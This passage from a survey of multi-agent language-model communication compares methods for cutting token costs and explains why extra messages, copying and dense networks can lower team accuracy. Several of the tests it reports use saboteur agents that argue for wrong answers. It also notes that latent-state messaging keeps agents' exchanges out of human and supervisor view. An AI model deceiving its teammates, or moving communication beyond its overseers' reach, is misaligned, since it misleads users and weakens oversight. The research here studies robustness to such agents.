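Step 3 is necessary because a product doesn't show which agent should advise the other. Suppose agents A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and each may send and receive one message. The first link goes from A to B. Without step 3, the next would go from C to A, so the least useful agent would advise the best one.

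Fan and colleagues tested both methods on teams of six agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds. In the third or fourth round, some agents began arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows results for the small model GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Links | Accuracy, two saboteurs | Accuracy, four saboteurs | Tokens per agent per round, two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
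| Everyone reads everyone | 64.9% | 41.4% | 741 |
| AgentPrune | 69.3% | 53.4% | 361 |
| TodyComm, no limit | 72.1% | 64.7% | 397 |
| TodyComm, one message in and one out | 71.9% | 70.6% | 378 |

AgentPrune halved the number of tokens and improved accuracy. TodyComm used slightly more tokens but was better at avoiding saboteurs. However, it scored lower than AgentPrune on medical questions with two saboteurs (61.0% compared with 66.7%). Limiting each agent to one message in and one out reduced TodyComm's token use by only about 4–5% on the MMLU test, but by about 27% on OpenBookQA.

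These tests provide little evidence about honest teams, in which removing a message is less likely to remove sabotage. Fan and colleagues leave such teams to future work. A single reliable agent scores 70.6% on MMLU. The best team with two saboteurs scored only 1.5 points higher, despite using about 9,500 tokens per question over 24 turns.

TodyComm used 47 million tokens in training to reach its best MMLU score with two saboteurs. It saves about 8,300 tokens per question compared with a fully connected team, so the team must answer about 5,700 questions to save as many tokens as training used. Stopping training at 14 million tokens, when accuracy was 69.9%, would reduce that to about 1,700 questions.

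### Skipping repetition and wasted steps

S2-MAD, a debate method that Zeng, Huang and colleagues published in 2025, keeps all the agents in the team but removes some of their exchanges. According to He and colleagues, it compares the agents' viewpoints, filters out redundant exchanges and lets agents skip a round if they have nothing new to add. Kar and Kumar write in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) that it saves up to 94.5% of tokens with little loss of accuracy.

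A saving that large is possible only if the original debate is long. In the previous section's example of four agents and three rounds, the first round used 1,200 of the 18,000 tokens. Ending the debate there would save 93%, so no filter could save 94.5% if every agent still answered once. The natural baseline for a debate filter is therefore a vote over the first-round answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, such a vote did about as well as the full debate.

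The filter also needs a good definition of "new". A filter that compared only conclusions would discard a message that supported the same candidate for a different reason. In the hidden-profile task, where most agents began with the same wrong candidate, such a filter would end the discussion before they could share their evidence for the right one.

On longer tasks, teams also waste tokens in other ways, such as repeating a failed step. SupervisorAgent monitors a team and intervenes after tool errors, repetitive loops and very long tool outputs. It decides when to intervene using rules and a measure of text similarity rather than another language model, according to He and colleagues. Kar and Kumar report that it cuts token use by about 29.5% with no loss of performance.

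Supervision saves tokens only if enough of its alarms are justified. If an undetected loop wastes 30,000 tokens and each intervention uses 2,000, supervision saves tokens when more than one alarm in 15 is justified. A STEAM agent makes the same kind of comparison to decide whether to send a message. False alarms can interrupt useful work, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well as token use.

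### Training agents to be brief

Agents can also learn to write shorter messages. Optima, which Chen, You and colleagues published in 2025, has agents solve the same task through many different conversations. It scores each conversation on whether the answer is correct, how many tokens it uses and how readable it is. Optima then trains the models on good conversations and on pairs in which one conversation is better than the other, and repeats the process with the improved models.

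Kar and Kumar report savings of up to 88.5% on mathematical reasoning. All three parts of the score matter. If training rewarded only brevity, agents would do best by saying nothing, just as the gates closed for good under a high message penalty. Without the readability part, agents might develop a shorthand that people and other models couldn't follow.

Some token savings need no training. CodeAgents replaces written instructions and plans with structured lists and code-like text. The paper reports that this reduced token use and improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the original text was there only to make complete sentences.

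### Sharing results and keeping reasoning private

*What Should Agents Say?* compares five ways to pass on an agent's output: in full, in a naturally concise form, as a conclusion, as a brief summary, or as a work product such as a plan. None was best in every test. Conclusions worked fairly well in a pipeline, where an agent could tell from the previous agent's role how to use its conclusion. They worked badly when two agents held different evidence, because each also needed to know what facts the other had and what was still missing.

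Sending only the work product often gave the best answers in the split-evidence test, but it used about three times as many tokens as the other methods. The agents talked for more turns because they no longer sent each other cues about when to stop.

The paper's own method, PACT (June 2026), adds a short record to the shared history instead of an agent's full output. The record has three parts:

- **Action**: what the agent did, or what the next agent should do.
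- **State**: the evidence or tool result that supports the message.
- **Result**: the fact, plan or other output that teammates can use.

For example, two agents have to find out whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. One agent has a paragraph that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844. In its record, the agent gives this date, quotes the relevant sentence and asks for the other magazine's founding year. The record takes about 40 tokens, compared with 480 for the full output.

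The agent still reasons in private, so most of the saving comes from teammates reading less. If the agent writes 480 tokens and teammates read its message twice, sharing the full output uses 1,440 tokens in total. Sharing the record, which is 92% shorter, uses about 560, a saving of 61%.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-32B, an open model. In the split-evidence test, two agents each had half the paragraphs needed to answer a question, and F1 measures how well their answer matched the correct one. In the pipeline, four agents planned, criticised, revised and solved problems.

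| Method | F1, split evidence | Tokens | Accuracy, pipeline | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shared history | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Only the latest message | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Debate among four agents | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

PACT used the fewest tokens and scored at least as well as the alternatives, but neither test compared it with a single agent working alone. In the split-evidence test, one agent could have read all ten paragraphs, so the result shows how to organise the task once it is divided but doesn't establish that it should be divided.

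With the smaller Qwen3-8B, cutting the records further by removing the action and state fields lowered F1 from 69.9 to 64.3 and increased token use by 13%. Messages with only the result were shorter, but they made it less clear how the receiver should use it.

The researchers also tried PACT on two coding systems, in which an agent rereads its own earlier turns. With SWE-agent, PACT halved the number of tokens read, from 315 million to 156 million, but problems solved fell from 128 to 121 out of 500. With OpenHands, problems solved rose from 97 to 115 and tokens per solved problem fell by 10%. The OpenHands figures imply that total token use rose by about 6%.

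### Passing internal states instead of text

A language model internally represents the text it has read as large arrays of numbers. When agents exchange text, the sender turns these arrays into words and the receiver turns the words back into arrays. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes LatentMAS, which lets agents pass the arrays directly.

Two related methods described by He and colleagues are Q-KVComm, which sends compressed internal states between agents, and KVComm, which saves computation when several agents read the same passage after different instructions. A model would normally process the passage again for each agent, because its internal states for the passage depend on the preceding text. KVComm estimates how the states would differ and reuses the earlier computation. This greatly reduces prompt-processing time, with negligible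 loss of accuracy.

Sending stored states instead of text can reduce the token count but increase the amount of data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stored states for one token take up 128 kilobytes at the usual precision, so a 300-token message would take up about 39 megabytes, compared with a kilobyte or two as text. This matters little if the agents share a computer's memory, but sending the states over a network could cost more than the tokens it saves, unless the agents compress the states heavily.

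People also can't read internal states, so a user couldn't check them for a mistaken fact or see why a team had changed its plan. A supervisor that looks for repeated text would have less text to check. The method requires access to the models' internal workings, which providers of closed models don't usually offer, and states from one model must be converted before a different model can use them.

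DebateOCR turns the debate history into an image, which keeps the text readable and lets a vision system encode it in fewer tokens. He et al. report that this makes the context grow linearly with the number of agents and rounds instead of quadratically, while preserving or improving accuracy.

### Setting a price for tokens and delay

Most of these methods aim to save tokens without specifying how much accuracy a saving is worth. Cai, Ning and Liu (2025), in *AgentBalance*, put all three quantities into one score:

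*R* = performance − λ₁ · token cost − λ₂ · delay.

The designer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which work like the message price in earlier sections. Token cost is measured in money, with separate prices for reading and writing tokens.

AgentBalance chooses a model for each agent before it chooses the links between them. It sorts the available models into four groups, from weak to strong, and picks a group based on its estimate of how hard the question is. It then matches models to roles, drops agents that aren't needed for the question and chooses links among the rest. Delays add up when each agent in a chain has to wait for the one before it, so AgentBalance predicts a limit on chain length and removes the weakest link from any chain that exceeds it.

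Cai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see which save the most. The table gives the total tokens used in each test and the average delay per question.

| Version | MATH accuracy | Cost | Delay | MMLU accuracy | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 75.8% | $0.50 | 99 s | 85.6% | $0.32 | 64 s |
| Keeps every agent | 75.8% | $0.82 | 141 s | 86.1% | $0.56 | 99 s |
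| Uses dense links | 74.4% | $0.63 | 171 s | 85.0% | $0.32 | 89 s |

Dropping unnecessary agents reduced costs by about 40% with almost no change in accuracy. Using fewer links saved 21% on MATH but only 1% on MMLU, though it cut the delay substantially on both. This fits Cai and colleagues' criticism of AgentPrune. They argue that removing links mainly reduces the text agents read, while writing usually costs more. For most of the models they used, a written token cost four times as much as a read one.

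With a budget of $0.07 for the whole MMLU test, AgentBalance scored 71.9%, compared with 61.8% for the next best method. However, the budgets in these comparisons closely match the costs of AgentBalance's own configurations, while the other methods' scores are interpolated between those of their own configurations. Over the full range of token budgets, the area under AgentBalance's performance curve was only 2% larger than the next best method's on MMLU and 0.2% larger on MATH, and it was slightly smaller on a coding test.

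The budgets leave out the cost of training. AgentBalance also always keeps at least two agents, so it can't choose a single strong agent even when that would be the best use of the money.

### Charging for each channel

In August 2026, Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposed choosing the members of a team and the links between them together. If *C* is the set of active agents and *G* the set of channels between them, the system maximises

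*U*(*C*, *G*) − Σ *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *U* is the value of the team's work minus the cost of running each agent, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of a channel between agents *i* and *j*. Channel costs include tokens, delay and the risk that one agent's mistake will spread to the other.

Suppose a critic would improve a coder's work by 3, running the critic costs 1, and each channel between agents costs 1. Adding the critic and a channel to the coder gains the team 1. If a planner already works with the coder, and a channel from the planner to the critic would add only 0.4, the team should leave that channel out.

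The formula assigns each channel a fixed cost, however many messages pass through it. That suits a connection with a fixed setup cost but fits a token bill poorly, since two agents that exchange one sentence would incur the same cost as two that debate for hours. The number of possible channel combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents, from 1,024 for five agents with ten possible channels to about 268 million for eight agents with 28.

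Eslami tests only a method for choosing agents, leaving the choice of channels to future work. The method repeatedly adds the agent that would increase the team's value most, and stops when the next one isn't worth its cost. In a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 tasks, it achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task, while activating all eight achieved 38.8%.

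The full team did poorly largely because of the penalties Eslami chose. Adding the penalties back to the average scores gives the full team about 0.82, slightly better than the 0.78 for the best teams. But its eight agents incurred penalties of 0.56, compared with about 0.10 for the best teams.

Choosing agents one at a time fails if they are valuable only together. When Eslami added bonuses for particular pairs, the method's score fell to as low as 66% of the best possible value. The myopic robot with two detectors made the same mistake. Errors in the estimated values also lowered the score, to 79% at the highest error level tested. A designer would have to estimate these values for real agents, and the simulation used no language models.

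### Why reported savings can't be ranked

The percentage of tokens a method saves depends on what it is compared with. In the pipeline test, the same PACT team used 13% fewer tokens than agents that passed on only the latest message, 42% fewer than agents with a full shared history and 81% fewer than a debate. Comparing these percentages with S2-MAD's best saving of 94.5% or SupervisorAgent's 29.5% therefore doesn't establish which method is more efficient.

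Methods also differ in which costs they count.

| Method | What the reported cost covers | Training | Single-agent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TodyComm | Tokens per agent per round | Reported separately | Accuracy on MMLU |
| PACT | Total tokens per problem in the team tests | None needed | None in the team tests |
| AgentBalance | Money for reading and writing, plus delay | Outside the budgets | None |

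Cutting the tokens a team reads can lower its bill by a smaller percentage than its token count if reading costs less per token than writing. He et al. cite teams that read three tokens for every one they write, and coding agents that read more than 150. Suppose writing costs four times as much per token as reading. Halving the amount read would then cut the first group's tokens by 38% but its bill by only 21%. For the coding agents, it would cut both by about half. Many providers also charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so removing that text saves less money.

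Token use can also vary greatly by chance. In one study that He and colleagues describe, coding agents used up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another. A small saving measured once may therefore disappear when researchers repeat the test.

Savings from different methods can't be added together, either. If one method removes 50% of tokens and another removes 40%, using both leaves 30% when they work independently, and more when they tend to remove the same text. A fair comparison would run every method on the same tasks and models, count the full cost, and include the single-agent and voting baselines from the previous section.

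### Crediting one message with a team's success

To learn which messages to keep, a system has to estimate how much each one helped. Most methods don't do this directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 works and systems up to May 2026. Only two of them gave feedback on individual messages, and only one, C3, estimated what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message.

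C3 does this by sampling substitute messages, but a substitute can change everything the agents say afterwards. Suppose four agents each write one message in each of three rounds, and a researcher tries eight substitutes for each of the 12 messages. Writing the substitutes and rerunning the later rounds each time requires 480 new messages, 40 times as many as in the original discussion.

Eight substitutes would still give only a rough estimate. If a message raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the team would need about 800 runs with it and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Giving every message the same credit takes much less computation, but Zhang points out that one criticism can keep a long task from failing while most other messages are routine.

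Even exact results may not show how to divide credit between reports. If two agents report the same essential fact, removing either report changes nothing, so each appears worthless. If the team needs two reports that contain different facts, removing either causes failure, so each appears responsible for the entire success. Zhang warns that a system may similarly count one gain twice if it rewards both a message and the decision to assign work to its sender.

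The Shapley value, which Eslami uses to assign credit to agents, avoids this by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. It would give each of the two reports half the credit in both cases. But it requires the value of many combinations of messages, and 12 messages can be combined in 4,096 ways. Messages are also harder to separate than agents, because a later message may exist only as a reply to an earlier one.

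## Why extra messages can lower performance even when they are free

Real teams sometimes do worse when they communicate more, even if their messages are free. According to the free-communication theorem, extra messages never hurt a team whose agents report everything they observe and make the best use of those reports. But real agents often send conclusions instead of observations, and their teammates may use those conclusions badly.

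Receivers may give a message the wrong weight, or have too little attention or memory to use everything they hear. They may repeat a teammate's error as if they had checked it themselves. They may also copy a teammate's solution and stop looking for a better one.

### How copying wastes votes

Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.7. If they answer independently, the probability that at least two are right is

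0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If the other two agents copy the first agent's answer, the majority is right 70% of the time. Even one copier removes the whole gain from voting, because the copier and the agent it copies always outvote the third. In a team of five, one copier lowers the majority's accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%, the same as for three independent agents.

Copying also makes the answer look more certain than it is. When three independent agents all agree, they are right 93% of the time, but if two have copied the first, all three always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A reader who doesn't know about the copying could mistake one agent's error for an answer that three agents reached independently.

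Hearing earlier answers can make a group lose information even if each agent reasons well. Suppose agents choose between two answers in turn, after hearing all the earlier choices, and each agent's own evidence independently favors the right answer 70% of the time. Each agent gives the answer it thinks most likely and follows its own evidence in a tie. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if its own evidence points the other way, and so should everyone after it. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. A long line of agents therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. A majority vote of seven agents who haven't heard each other is right 87% of the time.

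When agents announce their best guesses in turn, each agent from the third on is more likely to be right than it would be alone. But an agent that follows the earlier guesses doesn't reveal its own evidence, so the team loses that evidence. If the agents announced their evidence instead of their best guesses, hearing each other would do no harm.

Independent answers can also mislead a team that weighs them equally. Suppose one agent, the expert, is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so the team would do better to follow the expert. Even when both others disagree with the expert, the expert is right 80% of the time. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) examines this problem in teams of language models.

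### Robots that heard from too many others

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied how limited attention affects a swarm of 50 Kilobots, small robots that move about a centimetre per second. In an arena one metre square, the robots had to agree on the best of several sites and switch if a better one appeared.

Each robot stores one site and broadcasts the site's location, more often if it has rated the site as good. Every two seconds, the robot picks at random one of the messages it has received. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its own site and listens for another message. It then travels to the site named in that second message and measures its quality. The messages leave out quality so that one robot's inaccurate measurement doesn't spread.

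At the start, the whole robot swarm favoured a site with a quality of 0.6. A site of quality 0.8 then appeared, and a few robots found it. The swarm always switched to the better site when messages travelled only 10 centimetres, but it didn't switch reliably when messages reached every robot.

If the robots are spread evenly, each has about 1.5 neighbours with a 10-centimetre range, compared with 49 when everyone hears everyone. When one robot in the fully connected swarm has found the better site, each of the others has only about a 3% chance of picking its message. Any that do drop their old choice, but then listen again and probably return to the old site. Meanwhile, the discoverer hears only votes for the old site, so it soon drops the new one.

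Talamali and colleagues also modelled the swarm mathematically. In the simplest version, a robot that picks a conflicting message switches sites at once. Let *x* be the share of robots that favour the new site, *y* the share that favour the old one, and *q*ₓ and *q*ᵧ the qualities of the two sites. From their equations, messages help the new site gain support only if

*q*ₓ/(1 + *Ky*) > *q*ᵧ/(1 + *Kx*),

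where *K* is proportional to the number of robots and the square of their communication range. The table applies this condition to sites with qualities of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Relative range | *K* | Support the new site needs before messages help it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Any |
| 2 | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 16 | 42% |

Robots that find the new site themselves can still build support for it, but messages make this harder when the communication range is long.

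A very short range also slows the swarm's adaptation, because robots rarely hear from each other. In simulations, the swarm adapted fastest at an intermediate range. A long range was best when the robots only had to spread news and didn't vote. Robots with perfect sensors did well without any messages. Aust et al. (2022) reproduced the benefit of limited communication in a different task, in which robots judge a feature of their surroundings.

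The result applies most directly to very simple agents. The robots adapted faster when they followed the majority of their neighbours' votes instead of one vote picked at random, but they still benefited from having few neighbours. Talamali and colleagues suggest that robots able to store probabilities for several sites could decide faster and more accurately.

### Settling on a good solution too soon

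Copying can do harm even when agents know exactly how good each solution is. Suppose ten people sit in a ring, and each can see the solutions of the nearest two people on each side. One person has a solution that scores 60, which no small change can improve. The person opposite has one that scores 50, but one small change would raise it to 65 and a second to 90. News of the 60 takes three rounds to reach the person opposite, who has time to make both changes before then. If everyone could see everyone else, they would all copy the 60 in the first round and never find the 90.

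In simulations that Lazer and Friedman published in 2007, agents copied better solutions from their neighbours and otherwise tried small changes to their own. On complex problems, groups with fewer links found better solutions in the long run.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) tested this idea with 180 data scientists, who chose which variables to include in a statistical model. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting solutions for 15 rounds. One group was fully connected, and the other formed a ring in which each member was linked to four neighbours. In each round, participants could either copy someone else's solution or edit their own by adding or removing a variable.

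After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the ring. By the end, the ring's solution was better in all eight trials, by 20% on average. The ring found the best possible solution in four trials, while the fully connected groups never did. If network structure made no difference, the same kind of network would do better in all eight trials less than 1% of the time.

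Everyone saw four solutions, so too much information doesn't explain the difference. In the fully connected groups, these were the four best in the whole group, so everyone saw much the same ones. Good solutions spread more slowly around the ring, so its members kept a wider variety to build on, even though the groups explored equally often.

### When dense links help

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite. In its 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people, the well-connected groups did better. Participants searched a two-dimensional map, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents had to combine many choices that affected each other. If small improvements always lead to the best solution, a group loses nothing when everyone copies the member with the best solution so far.

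The best network density also depends on how people learn from each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, dense networks do better when people adopt the most common solution, and sparse networks do better when people copy the best member. A common solution takes time to gain support, whereas a single good result can spread through a dense network immediately.

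The simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also let people combine their different perspectives to find solutions they would miss alone. Dense networks were best when people mostly collaborated, and sparse ones when they mostly copied. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently.

Brackbill and Centola's design made copying especially risky because participants could change only one variable at a time and the system rejected any change that made a solution worse. Someone who copied a solution that no single change could improve had no way to explore further from there. The results are good evidence about groups under pressure to improve at every step, but people who can accept a temporary setback may lose less by copying.

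### Mixed teams of language models

Different language models can find different solutions, which is one reason to combine them. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested whether teams keep this advantage when their members read each other's work. They used 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square, and a program scored each solution. Some teams used one model, while others mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer leading models by 2026. Every method had the same limits on tokens and time.

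The table shows how much interaction changed the score on eight of the problems, compared with the same agents working separately. A score of 0 is no better than a trivial solution, and 1 matches the best known one. The last two columns show the averages without the Erdős overlap problem.

| Method | One model | Mixed models | One model, without Erdős | Mixed models, without Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
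| Each agent revises the last one's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| One agent solves, one criticises, one revises | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Separate solutions, then one agent combines them | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Across all eight problems, the first three methods helped single-model teams and hurt mixed ones, a loss that Ann and colleagues call the interaction tax. But when the Erdős problem is excluded, a clear difference remains only for debate. On that problem, GPT-4o gave the same simple answer every time, which scored higher than the other models' averages, so a mixed team working separately could do well just by including GPT-4o. In a separate test on three problems, mixing models raised the score by 0.188, but by only 0.014 when the Erdős problem was excluded.

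The evidence that solutions became more alike is also mixed. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction, but that drop occurred when one agent combined solutions that the others had written separately. In debate, the average distance was 0.312.

Scores from individual rounds are better evidence that debate can hurt performance. On one number problem, where lower scores are better, the mixed team's score improved from 889 to 72 after exchanging criticism, then worsened to 274 after reading full solutions. The single-model team kept improving, from 436 to 132 to 66.

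Ann and colleagues argue that criticism helps when a fault is easy to find. In a knapsack problem, where a set of items must stay under a weight limit, mixed debate teams produced valid solutions in 10 of 10 runs and single-model teams in 2. In a problem that forbids any three evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 7 and 11, mixed teams produced no valid solutions and single-model teams produced 6. But when Gemini worked alone, adding criticism raised its share of valid solutions from 0% to 47% on the knapsack problem and from 0% to 73% on the number problem. The ease of finding faults therefore doesn't fully explain the results, because criticism also helped Gemini a lot on the number problem, where faults are harder to find.

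Team size may also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction between language models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. These effects didn't grow in proportion to group size, so a test with a few agents may not predict how a large group will behave.

### Keeping the messages and using them better

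The simplest fix is to have agents answer independently before they share anything. Ann and colleagues recommend having different models propose solutions separately, ranking the solutions with an automatic checker, and allowing criticism only if the checker can identify specific violations. Adding a model to combine the solutions may help little. On five of seven problems, the combining model copied the best solution at least 80% of the time, and on another it made the result worse half the time.

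Delayed sharing works in a similar way. In earlier work, Talamali and colleagues got the best results from robots that explored without communicating before they began to exchange votes. Both sites had a fair amount of support by the time the voting began. But a team with a very short deadline may do better to share at once, since Brackbill and Centola's fully connected groups were ahead after one round.

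Receivers can also combine messages more carefully. If each report names the original observer, a receiver can count repeated reports of the same observation only once. If the team knows how reliable each member is, it can give an expert's report more weight. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) studies another option, merging agents' beliefs into a less precise one, which helped more in larger populations.

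Checking a claim before repeating it can stop errors from spreading, as when the Kilobots measured each site for themselves. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors did the most damage in teams whose outputs nobody checked. But checking takes time, and it isn't possible if only the sender could see the evidence.

### What a message price would change

A message price could remove some of this harm by discouraging repetition. In the fully connected swarm, most broadcasts named a site the receivers already favoured. If the robots could estimate a message's value, even a small price would stop those broadcasts, and the discoverer's message would be much easier to hear. Making every robot send half as often would not help in the same way, because votes for the old site would still outnumber the discoverer's by the same ratio.

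Charging for messages does little to reduce copying. In the three-agent vote, one broadcast is enough for the other two agents to copy the answer. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, if people had been charged for each solution they saw, the total charge would have been the same in both networks, even though one network produced better results. These teams need different rules for when agents share solutions and how receivers use them.

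A price also doesn't correct the weight that receivers give to each message. In the expert example, it might keep the two weaker agents from voting, but only if they knew that their votes would do harm. If they didn't, it could just as easily keep the expert from voting.

Penalizing messages by length could make copying harder to detect. Agents would have a reason to send a short conclusion without the evidence or its source. A receiver that got the same conclusion from two teammates then couldn't tell whether they had made separate observations or one had copied the other.
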